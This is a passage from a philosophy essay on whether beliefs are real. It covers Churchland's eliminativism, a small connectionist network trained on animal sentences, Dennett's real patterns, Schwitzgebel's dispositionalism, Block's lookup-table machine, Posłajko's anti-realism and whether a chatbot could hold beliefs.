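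If so, this is a surprising fact about how beliefs form, which the everyday notion of belief gives no reason to expect. Representationalists can explain it by saying that the mind stores a sentence as a belief by default and marks it as false in a separate step. Posłajko says there is no good evidence yet of surprising generalisations about beliefs, but this would be one.

Gilbert's result may not be very general. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found no such effect for statements that are informative when false. For example, anyone who learns that a man doesn't own a television learns something about him. Gilbert's result also doesn't show what form the information took in the participants' minds. A vague impression that the robber was violent could have lengthened the prison term as much as a stored sentence about his behaviour.

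### Churchland's case for replacing folk psychology

Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that folk psychology may turn out to be as wrong as alchemy.

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could be false.
2. It leaves a great deal about the mind unexplained.
3. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years.
4. It doesn't fit with neuroscience and the other sciences that explain human behaviour.
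5. A theory with this record is a serious candidate for outright replacement, and the things it posits may not exist.

To support the first step, Churchland lists some of the laws he thinks people rely on when they explain each other's behavior. One is that anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. He compares this with the law that a body with mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The law about belief uses a relation between propositions in the way the physical law uses a relation between numbers.

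Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean a theory that people store in their heads and use to predict each other, or the collection of everyday claims about beliefs and desires that they would agree to. If people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, as simulation theorists think, there may be no stored theory for Churchland to call false, though the everyday claims could still be false.

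For the second step, Churchland lists sleep, mental illness, memory and the ability to catch a ball on the run. Sleep is one of the weaker examples, because a theory of why people act as they do need not explain why they sleep, just as a theory of the tides need not explain earthquakes. Learning is a better example. Folk psychology treats learning as gaining new beliefs, but Churchland thinks infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs, so they must first learn in some other way.

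Churchland also thinks that people today are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining each other. He adds that the commonsense theory applies to less than it once did, since people used to attribute anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. But decision theory is a large improvement on anything Sophocles had, and if Hausman is right, it idealises ordinary beliefs and desires. Churchland would have to say that decision theorists are describing something else.

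*What Price Neurophilosophy?* usefully compares folk psychology's fit with neuroscience to a case from genetics. Biologists could not reduce classical genetics, the study of inheritance that began with Mendel, to molecular genetics, but this was no reason to abandon it. Folk psychology could likewise fail to reduce to neuroscience and still be worth keeping.

Functionalists have a more general reply. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, people with very different brains can share it, and no theory of what brains are made of can replace the concept of belief. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way, whatever chemists discovered. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant tending to shine, to melt when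 heated and so on.

This is a good warning against defences that would work for any theory, but it doesn't show that folk psychology is like alchemy. Churchland himself says ordinary people explain and predict each other with remarkable success. He attributes whatever success the alchemists had to practical know-how rather than their theory, and he would have to say the same about our success with each other.

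He also admits that he has no replacement to offer. He imagines scientists describing the brain's states as solids in a space of four or five dimensions, and sentences as projections of those solids into fewer dimensions. He also imagines people linking their brains by radio. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a brain, and he estimates that they can carry at least 200 million bits of information a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People whose brains were linked might give up language and, with it, stop attributing beliefs. Neuroscientists still have nothing that would let Franz's colleagues stop mentioning what he wants.

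### A network with no separate beliefs

Even if folk psychology is false, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, observe that ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that those planets don't exist. We do conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist, because nothing in modern chemistry is enough like it. Ramsey and his colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. They suggest looking for something in the new theory that could be what the old theory was describing, and admit that this depends on judgement.

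"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" holds that, to count as beliefs, states must have content, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and be separate from one another. The paper calls this combination "propositional modularity". People treat beliefs as separate when they say, for instance, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten that the car keys were in the refrigerator, and had forgotten nothing else.

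In their main example, a woman called Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She goes there. According to common sense, either desire or both could have caused her to go. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, though she would have gone for the email if he had been away. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have inferred it from only one of these beliefs.

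Ramsey and his colleagues then built a small artificial neural network in which such distinctions seem to make no sense. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. A unit takes in the activity of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by the strength or "weight" of the connection, and adds the results to a number of its own, called a bias:

activity = s(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of the earlier units, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, b is the bias, and s is a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

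The researchers gave the network 16 sentences about animals, each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, and trained it to answer above 0.9 for the ten true ones and below 0.1 for the six false ones. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases a little at a time until the answers come out right. Four of the sentences were:

| Sentence | Code for the animal | Code for the rest | Right answer |
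|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |

Every code begins with two ones, so the first input unit is active for every sentence, and a change to any of its weights can affect all 16 answers. "Dogs have fur" activates eight input units, each of which is also active for other sentences, so no weight is used only for that sentence. The network even got some sentences right that were not in its training set, such as "Cats have legs".

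In an older kind of computer model, each remembered sentence has its own node, so a programmer can delete one sentence without affecting the rest, and can check whether a particular sentence played any part in an answer. In the trained network, all the weights and biases together store all the sentences. When the researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first in many places, and they could find no part that stood for the extra sentence. If Alice's brain is like this, they argue, no part of it could be a desire to see her assistant that acted while her desire to send email did nothing.

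Ramsey and his colleagues consider several ways of finding beliefs in the network. One candidate is the distinctive pattern of activity that "Dogs have fur" produces in the hidden units. But that pattern lasts only while the sentence is the network's input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one disposition can't be causally active while another is inactive.

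They admit that the network might store the sentences separately in some way nobody has noticed, which would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers who look for belief-like states inside language models are looking for something similar in much larger networks.

The conclusion that there are no beliefs is also conditional on human memory working like this network, and Ramsey and his colleagues take no position on whether it does. One reason to doubt that it does is that Henry will remember that the keys are in the refrigerator after being told once, whereas the researchers had to train a new network to add one sentence about fish. As Ramsey recalls in *Belief and cognitive architecture*, Fodor defended the reality of beliefs by appealing to the plausibility of the view that the mind processes symbols. Someone who is surer that Alice has separate desires than that her brain resembles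 the network can accept the conditional and reject the network as a model of her.

### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Many people first respond to eliminativism by objecting that nobody could believe it, because if it is true, nobody believes anything. Churchland considers a more careful version of this objection. In this version, a statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the eliminativist's statement is meaningless and can't be true.

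Churchland replies that this objection assumes a theory of meaning that eliminativists reject. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, a critic might have said that anyone who denied that living things contain a "vital spirit" was refuting himself. If the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. This argument fails because it assumes that people need a vital spirit to be alive, which is what the speaker denies.

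The comparison is partly fair, but biologists can now say what makes something alive without mentioning vital spirit. Eliminativists have no comparable account of what makes a statement meaningful or true without mentioning what anyone believes or intends. Churchland makes this problem harder for himself when he speculates that people might replace language with a system of signals that are neither true nor false, because they could not use those signals to say that folk psychology is false.

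Still, the claim that there are no beliefs doesn't contradict itself. It was true four billion years ago, when there was nobody to believe anything. The eliminativist has to explain what someone is doing when she asserts it now, but his opponents haven't shown that he could never do so.

Introspection doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that eliminativists challenge mental states that even Descartes took for granted. Churchland thinks people describe their inner states using a theory they have learned, so their certainty that they have beliefs may be as misplaced as the old certainty that the stars turn round the earth.

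### Roles without mechanisms

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in *In Defence of Folk Psychology* (1990), deny that common sense commits anyone to a particular mechanism. As functionalists, they hold that Franz believes there is coffee at Starbucks if he is in a state with the right role. People's behaviour gives us plenty of evidence that they are in such states, and therefore that they have beliefs, whatever neuroscientists learn about how brains work.

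Jackson and Pettit reply to the objection that neurons cause all of our behavior and beliefs cause none of it. As Horowitz explains their view, a property can be causally relevant by ensuring that something is there to produce the effect. They often illustrated this with a flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break it, but the temperature is still relevant because it ensured that some molecule or other would. Franz's belief could likewise ensure that one neural process or another would take him to Starbucks.

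Evidence could show that nothing fills the roles, so this defence is not the alchemist's trick. If we discovered that somebody on another planet was moving Franz's limbs by radio, we would have to stop explaining his walk by his beliefs.

Alice is a harder case for Jackson and Pettit. We might try to find out which desire moved her by asking what she would have done without it, but she would have gone to the office without either one, as long as she had the other. They could point to finer details of her behaviour. If she went straight to her assistant's desk and left without switching on her computer, she probably came to see him. If no such detail favours either desire, perhaps there is no answer. I doubt that common sense rules this out, since people often say that they don't know which of two reasons made them do something. (Philosophers also dispute whether ordinary people think of beliefs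 as inner causes at all.)

### Kozak on the rules of reasoning

Piotr Kozak argues in the same issue of Studia Semiotyczne that we need beliefs to explain how standards of good reasoning affect what people do. He imagines students who believe that 3 is greater than 2 and that 2 is greater than 1, but also that 3 is less than 1. A teacher can tell them that they ought to change their minds, and sometimes they do. His argument is roughly this:

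1. We should accept that the things our best theories can't do without exist.
2. Our best theories of reasoning need beliefs to explain how norms of rationality influence people.
3. Norms can influence people in this way only if beliefs have causal powers and have contents stable enough to tell apart.
4. So beliefs exist, have causal powers and can be told apart.

The first premise comes from W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam's argument that we should believe in numbers because physicists can't do without them. To illustrate the third, suppose one of Franz's colleagues thinks that if he is in the building, his coat is on its hook. She sees an empty hook and concludes that he has gone out. Kozak says that unless something supernatural happened, her earlier attitudes must have caused the new one.

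People often reason badly. In one version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The right answer is the 8 and the red card. Kozak reports that fewer than a tenth of the people in Wason's original study answered correctly, but he thinks it is enough for his argument that some did.

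Churchland had already suggested a reply, which is that neuroscientists will one day restate our standards of good thinking without mentioning beliefs. Until they do, Kozak can fairly say that our current theories need beliefs. But he also claims that people must believe a rule of logic is valid in order to follow it, which raises a problem Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If the colleague needs a belief about the rule to draw her conclusion, she seems to need another belief about how to apply the first, and so on without end. It is better to say that she reasons in accordance with the rule because of how her mind works, and her beliefs about the coat and the hook can still be causes.

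Kozak's conclusion also supports Fodor less than it might seem to, because Kozak says that beliefs need not be sentences in an inner language. He says they might be more like a score of 10 on the Apgar scale, which midwives and doctors use to sum up several facts about a newborn's health.

### Horowitz on inner states without content

Horowitz thinks that folk psychology succeeds because people have inner states of roughly the kind Fodor described, but that these states are not about anything. He agrees with philosophers of science who hold that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that produce that success. When we say that the woman at the station believes her train will be late if there is snow, we attribute both a content and a logical form, "if P, then Q". Horowitz argues that the form is enough to explain why she goes on to think "Q", so we have no reason to posit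 the content.

Fodor is vulnerable here because, in his own account, the brain responds only to the form of its symbols. If only the form has effects, one can reasonably ask what the content adds.

But the form alone doesn't explain why Franz ended up at Starbucks. His belief about where to buy stamps has the same form, and acting on it would have taken him to the post office. To predict where he would go, his colleagues had to know that the belief was about coffee. Horowitz could say that one inner symbol is connected to the coffee shop through Franz's eyes and legs, and another to the post office. Many philosophers would answer that such connections are at least part of what gives a symbol its content. Horowitz would then need to show that the connections can guide Franz to the right shop without giving him any thoughts about it.

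### What Hausman's argument can do against eliminativism

Hausman's argument doesn't answer eliminativism, because he addresses only people who accept the everyday view and grants that philosophers can challenge it. Churchland could agree that an economist who doubts preferences must also doubt that her son prefers chocolate, and advise her to doubt both. Churchland thinks it is reasonable to posit unobservable states to explain what people do, as long as no better explanation is available. He doubts beliefs because he expects a better explanation to emerge, not because they are unobservable.

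Hausman's argument does show how much an eliminativist has to give up. If there are no beliefs, the aunt doesn't think that aeroplanes can fly, and nobody has ever taken a coat honestly believing it was his own. Even the narrower conclusion about Alice would mean giving something up. Suppose an employer dismisses a pregnant woman who has often been late. A tribunal may have to decide whether he did it because of her pregnancy or her lateness. If his brain contained nothing that could count as one reason acting without the other, the tribunal's question might have no answer.

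A theory can be true even if it requires us to give up a lot, but we should want strong evidence before accepting it. So far the evidence against beliefs consists of Churchland's complaints about folk psychology, his guesses about future neuroscience and a network that learned 16 sentences about animals. The mother's evidence for her son's preference comes from years of watching him choose ice cream.

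Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, draws a comparison that supports Hausman. Quantum physicists have not vindicated the everyday belief in medium-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables and chairs. Similarly, if scientists found that the brain works like a network, it wouldn't follow that folk psychology is false. People could accept what physicists told them about tables because they had never meant anything very definite about what was inside one. Whether the mother could accept what neuroscientists find inside her son as easily depends on how much she means to claim about what is inside him when she says what he prefers.

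## The view that beliefs are patterns or surface dispositions

Fodor and Churchland disagree about whether anyone has beliefs, but they agree that the answer depends on what is in people's heads. Other philosophers think it depends instead on how people act, reason and feel. In their view, Franz can believe there is coffee at Starbucks even if no separate part of his brain corresponds to that belief.

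### Patterns in dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity may lie in the empty air under the seat, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps an engineer work out whether the chair will tip over. Other points are just as easy to define but useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock Dennett has ever lost. One critic told him that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real, so he turned to the simpler question of when a pattern in data is real.

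He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black squares, and changed some dots at random. In one picture the squares are almost perfect, and in another the noise has wiped them out.

The obvious way to send someone one of these pictures is to say whether each dot is black or white. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the squares are nearly perfect, sending the rule for making them and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

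The saving depends on the noise. If the program flips each dot with probability q, a standard result in information theory says that the best code for the exceptions takes on average about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 422 |
| 1 in 4 | 730 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits. With a quarter of the dots flipped, the squares are still a real pattern, though using them shortens the message by less than a fifth. With half of the dots flipped, using them doesn't shorten the message at all.

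### From dots to chess players

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", crawls diagonally across the grid. The rule covers only individual cells, and no cell ever moves, but someone who tracks gliders can predict a good deal without calculating what every cell will do.

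In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar parts, though it might need about ten trillion cells. An onlooker could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell, many thousands of times. She could also ask what the best move would be for a player who wanted to win. She could do this in her head, though it is riskier because the program may play badly or a stray glider may crash into it. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. He thinks it saves us as much work when we predict each other. Anyone can predict that a woman will duck if somebody throws a brick at her, though nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from there to her muscles.

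On this view, Franz's colleagues have found a real pattern in what he does. Astrologers also claim to see patterns, but Dennett remarks that people get rich by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. He also holds that beliefs can be causes. A sign saying "Free Lunch" may draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, because more passersby in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. He thinks that anyone who discovers a dependable difference of this kind has discovered a cause.

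Dennett's test may count too many patterns as real. With a long enough codebook, somebody could translate the raindrops on a window into a game of chess. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to work out the interpretation. The raindrops fail this test because the codebook would have to contain more or less the whole game.

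### Making sense of a stranger

Dennett is an interpretationist, which means he holds that an agent has whichever beliefs and desires best make rational sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson reached a similar view by imagining an interpreter who meets a man whose language she doesn't know. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, she may guess the words mean it is raining. But he might mistake rain for snow and mean that it is snowing. She can't work out what he means without knowing what he believes, or vice versa, so she has to assume he is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought there is nothing more to know about someone's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn.

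David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer also relies on charity. Karl should turn out to have roughly the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable after a life like his. This helps with the woman and her umbrella, whose choices fit two different combinations of belief and desire. If she has just heard that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and such forecasts have usually been right, charity favours the combination on which she thinks the probability is 0.3. But Lewis was a functionalist who took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour. He used charity to identify which state is which belief, whereas Dennett doesn't require beliefs to match inner states.

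Because of this difference, Dennett has to accept that some questions about what people believe have no answer. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella in different ways. Both usually predict her actions well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If neither man can improve his method by studying his mistakes, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact that makes one interpretation the true one. He rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of reporting the same facts, because switching scales never changes a prediction.

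This is hard to accept about Ella. Her family would want to know whether she had meant to die, and they would not think the answer depended on whose method someone preferred. When two people disagree about what somebody wants, usually one of them has missed something. Dennett's case is possible, but he gives no reason to think it is common.

### Fitting a profile well enough

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to fit, well enough, a profile of conduct, thought and feeling that people associate with that belief. It gives interpreters no special role. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to look there when he wants one, say yes if asked whether there is any, conclude that he needn't stop at the shop, and feel surprised if he finds the fridge empty. Strict behaviourists would leave out the surprise. Nobody has to fit the whole profile.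 If the man says there is no beer because he wants to keep it for himself, this doesn't count against his believing that there is some. Schwitzgebel excuses the mismatch by referring to what the man wants, so he is not trying to define belief without using other mental words.

Some people fit only part of a profile. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads an email saying a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual, though if someone had asked him at breakfast, he would have said it was closed. In another, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel thinks such people are in between believing and not believing. Once we know how Ben is disposed to act, talk and feel, there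 is nothing more to discover about whether he "really" believes the bridge is closed, just as there is nothing more to discover about whether a man is bald once we know how much hair he has.

Representationalists can say instead that people store conflicting beliefs in different places. In Studia Semiotyczne, the philosopher Witold Hensel illustrates this with someone who stores both "Marty loves cheesecake" and "Marty hates cheesecake" and acts on one or the other depending on the circumstances. This might explain why Ben answers correctly at breakfast and then takes the wrong road. Schwitzgebel could accept the mechanism and still deny that we can tell from it which of the two Ben believes.

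According to the editors, Schwitzgebel prefers the surface because we care about how a belief shows, not how the brain produces it. That is true of Ben's employer, who wants to know whether Ben will be late, but less true of a psychologist who wants to change how Juliet reacts to her students and needs to know what produces the reaction. Schwitzgebel's view is a form of superficialism, which holds that beliefs exist but consist in surface facts, not in a deep inner structure.

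### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known objection to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. Suppose programmers store in a machine every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. The machine could discuss a divorce or a late train as sensibly as a person could. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the only intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

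Dennett's account seems to count this machine as a believer. The woman can predict its replies by supposing that it believes her train is late, and this takes far less effort than reading the stored conversations.

Dennett's main answer was that nobody could build such a machine. If the woman had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, and took 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that could converse so well would have to work in some other way, so good conversation may still be good evidence of intelligence. But Block was asking what intelligence is. If the machine would lack beliefs, having them takes more than behaving as if one had them, even if the two always go together in practice.

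Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. A theory of belief can add a condition of this sort without requiring sentences in the head. When Franz hears that Starbucks has closed, he combines the news with other things he believes and wants, and so he stays at his desk, warns a colleague and fills the office pot. If someone tells Block's machine that Starbucks has closed, its later replies will also fit the news, but only because the programmers wrote each of them in advance. The machine uses its record of the conversation only to find the next line to copy. A functionalist can therefore say that nothing in it does the job of a belief.

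This is the most convincing reply, but anyone who gives it concedes that belief is not purely a matter of surface facts. Schwitzgebel can reply differently, because he includes feelings in the profile of a belief. The machine presumably never feels surprised, so it doesn't fully fit the profile of any belief. But it fits the rest as well as anyone does, so he may have to call it an in-between case, while Block sees a clear case of a machine with no beliefs.

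### Fictional beliefs and unreal ones

Fictionalists think that talk about beliefs is a useful fiction. According to Adam Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), for example, we talk as if people kept something like notes inside their heads. Krzysztof Posłajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) raises the difficulty that treating a sentence as fiction seems to require a different attitude from the one we take to sentences about the actual world, and fictionalists deny that such attitudes are real. Fictionalists could try to explain pretence by what people do. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone will talk into it and later eat it. But if such tendencies are enough for pretending, fictionalists need to say why they are not enough for believing.

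Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but are not real. He thinks they exist because we can truly say that people have them. To be real, in his sense, something must also be reasonably natural, which means that its instances must be objectively alike, help to explain what happens, and be explainable in terms of more basic properties. Gold passes this test, since all gold has the same kind of atom and melts at the same temperature. Posłajko thinks we have no good evidence that beliefs pass it. According to the editors of Studia Semiotyczne, he compares believing something with being a chair. We can truly say that a deckchair and a throne are both chairs without supposing that chairs form a natural kind.

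The comparison with chairs supports Hausman, even though the title of his book sounds like a denial of what Hausman says. Chairs have no common essence, but nobody doubts for that reason that there is a chair in the kitchen. Likewise, the mother at the ice-cream counter has no reason to doubt that her son prefers chocolate just because preferences have no common essence. Hausman doesn't mention natural kinds in his realist claims about truth, existence and knowledge.

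### Whether beliefs are a natural kind after all

Posłajko uses fairly relaxed accounts of natural kinds. Richard Boyd held that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps the cluster together, as natural selection does in a species. Muhammad Ali Khalidi doesn't require a mechanism and asks mainly whether a category supports robust and surprising generalisations. Posłajko thinks belief fails even Khalidi's test, partly because cognitive scientists seem to use the word for several different things.

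Tadeusz Zawidzki replies in Studia Semiotyczne that the success of ordinary people should count too. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving herself away has to keep track of what the suspect believes. Posłajko's doubt that people use a theory of beliefs to predict each other is often justified, for instance when we expect a driver to stop at a red light, but not in the detective's case. Zawidzki also thinks the mechanism could be outside the brain. Natural selection tends to produce animals whose behaviour makes sense in light of beliefs and desires, and people train one another. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus will also accept that Columbus is south of Cleveland, because others hold him to what he has said.

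Devin Sanchez Curry argues that beliefs are real because of the part they play in the lives of people who attribute them. Posłajko had considered a similar view and objected that the attributors may have important properties in common even if the believers don't. Social scientists can likewise explain a great deal by how people classify each other by race, without supposing that the people classified share a racial nature. Curry answers that attributions of belief differ from accusations of witchcraft, which are never true. Suppose Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup, and she bets on how they will bet. She can expect to win only if she is right about them, so facts about Jan and Lena must help explain her success.

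Curry's argument works well against Posłajko because it assumes only what Posłajko accepts, that some attributions are true. But a similar argument would show that chairs are real. If Alicja is right that there is a chair in the next room, she will be able to sit down there. Curry may be happy with that, but then "real" has a much weaker sense than Posłajko intended.

Hensel thinks this problem affects the whole debate. On strict accounts of natural kinds, even acids and tigers don't qualify, because chemists have no single concept of an acid and the boundaries of species are blurred. On relaxed accounts, too many categories qualify. Posłajko gives choleric personality as an example of an arbitrary category, but doctors made seemingly successful predictions with it for well over a thousand years. Hensel also complains that realists drop a claim about beliefs whenever someone refutes it, yet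 still call themselves realists. He wants them to say which generalisations of folk psychology they are defending. Hausman mostly does this, since he states his assumptions about preferences and grants that they are only roughly true.

Posłajko argued that interpretationists face a dilemma. If a person's beliefs depend on what interpreters actually judge, it is hard to see how an interpreter could be wrong. If they depend on what a correct interpretation would include, mentioning interpretation adds nothing. According to the editors of Studia Semiotyczne, Bruno Mölder answers that beliefs depend on canonical ascriptions, not on whatever an interpreter happens to judge. On Curry's answer, Alicja's idea of how someone who expected Poland to qualify would act and feel sets the standard, but she can be wrong about whether Jan meets it.

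### What ordinary people think beliefs are

Posłajko is an anti-realist about beliefs, but he doesn't think a category is unreal merely because it isn't natural. He says that if ordinary people regard a category as superficial, and it is, then their concept is accurate and the resulting view looks like realism. Presumably this is true of chairs, since nobody expects them to share a hidden structure. He thinks beliefs are different because ordinary people take them to be concrete inner causes of behaviour, and he wants the concept revised. If he is wrong about what ordinary people think, his view is much closer to realism than he says.

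Some of Posłajko's evidence comes from language. Frances Egan had pointed out that people say "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health". The "because" seems to work as it does in "The fire started because the wiring was overloaded". Posłajko also relies on psychologists who study how people understand one another, since much of their work assumes that beliefs are inner causes.

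In *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, Annemarie Kalis rejects both arguments. She notes that Egan herself didn't think such remarks commit anyone to a view about how the mind is organised. People use "because" loosely, and they can say that honesty pays without thinking that honesty is an object. Psychologists may make their assumptions only because they have read the same philosophers as Posłajko. Posłajko allows that people may talk about beliefs more loosely in ordinary conversation than they would if asked what beliefs are, but Kalis doubts that most of them would describe beliefs as inner causes even then.

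She also draws on studies of other languages and cultures. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka found words for knowing and wanting in every language she examined, but not for believing. The anthropologist Matthew Carey studied communities in the Moroccan High Atlas where people usually explain what a man does by his other behaviour or his appearance (that he is unshaven, for example) rather than by what he thinks. These findings count against any claim about what all human beings assume. They are weaker evidence against Posłajko, who was writing about educated Westerners. People may also avoid mentioning each other's thoughts out of tact, and Carey doesn't conclude that these communities have no idea of an inner life.

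In Studia Semiotyczne, Joanna Komorowska-Mach takes a position between the two. She agrees with Posłajko that people believe in inner causes, but she doubts that they think of those causes as separate beliefs. Infants can follow what someone is trying to do before there is any evidence that they distinguish beliefs from desires. She suggests that adults also grasp a person's outlook as a whole, and divide it up when they have to put it into words. Nobody asks how many beliefs a man has about his car. Similarly, we can say that branches broke because it was windy without thinking that windiness is a thing. She claims only that this account is plausible enough to shift the burden of proof. She also doubts that an ordinary survey could settle the matter, because the questions would push people to use philosophers' categories.

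Reactions to Block's machine are some evidence for her view. Many people deny that the machine has beliefs, which would be odd if they thought beliefs were only a matter of behavior. They seem to care about what goes on inside it. But they can object to the stored conversations without expecting a human head to contain a separate item for each belief. This evidence is limited, since most of the people who have considered the machine are philosophers or their students.

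The concept of belief may also have more than one strand. Zawidzki points out that if a man says his team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can ask him to explain himself or change his bet, instead of withdrawing the claim that he believes it will lose, as a doctor would withdraw a diagnosis after a negative test. Attributing a belief to someone can therefore hold him to a standard as well as explain what he does. Schwitzgebel thinks that some strands suit his view and others suit representationalism, and that we should choose between them according to our purposes.

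How much Hausman's argument shows depends on whether Posłajko or Kalis is right about what ordinary people mean when they attribute beliefs and preferences. If Posłajko is right, they mean their attributions in the "heavy-duty" sense, as claims about inner causes, and the mother is less well placed to know that her son prefers chocolate. On Posłajko's view, her remark could still be true, but only if we revised its meaning. If Kalis is right, they mean their attributions in the "light-duty" sense. The mother's remark can then stand as she meant it, but Hausman's argument gives us no reason to prefer Fodor's theory of belief to Dennett's or Schwitzgebel's.

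If Komorowska-Mach is right, the mother is committed to a little more, because something in the boy must explain why he reaches for the brown tub. But she need not suppose that his liking for chocolate and his wish to have what his brother is having are separate states.

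## Whether the commonsense case extends to artificial agents

Suppose the mother from the ice-cream counter is planning her son's birthday and asks for help from a chatbot, a language model trained to hold conversations. She mentions what he usually orders, and the chatbot recommends a chocolate cake because he seems to prefer chocolate. The mother knows what her son prefers, but it is less clear whether the chatbot believes anything about him or wants the party to go well.

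Hausman was writing about economists and the people they study, so extending his argument to the chatbot goes beyond anything he claimed.

### An old kind of state in a new kind of thing

Part of the argument extends easily to artificial agents. If a neighbour tells the mother that nobody could know what a chatbot believes because beliefs are invisible, she can answer that her son's preferences are invisible too. The neighbour must then either give up this reason or doubt what everyone knows about the boy.

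However, few people who doubt that chatbots have beliefs rely on this reason. The neighbour probably thinks that a chatbot is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs. If so, he can still believe everything other people believe about sons and aunts, just as someone who denies that cars get thirsty can still believe that people do. Hausman's imaginary anti-realist couldn't keep these everyday beliefs, because economists attribute preferences to the same people as their families do.

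In the chatbot's favour, the belief is of a familiar kind, unlike Marx's labour value. Many people believe that the boy prefers chocolate, and if the chatbot believes it too, only the believer is new. Scientists have extended familiar properties to new things before. Aristotle's followers thought the heavenly bodies were neither heavy nor light, but Newton argued that the Moon falls towards the earth as an apple does, and supported this by calculating how far it falls in a minute. He needed evidence, but nobody could fairly have objected that weight was a mysterious new property.

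Not every such extension makes sense, since the number seven, unlike the Moon, can't be weighed. Whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the chatbot depends on what beliefs are. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, we can investigate whether anything in the chatbot plays it. If only living things with feelings can have beliefs, we may be able to rule out beliefs in the chatbot without investigating. Common sense doesn't decide between these views.

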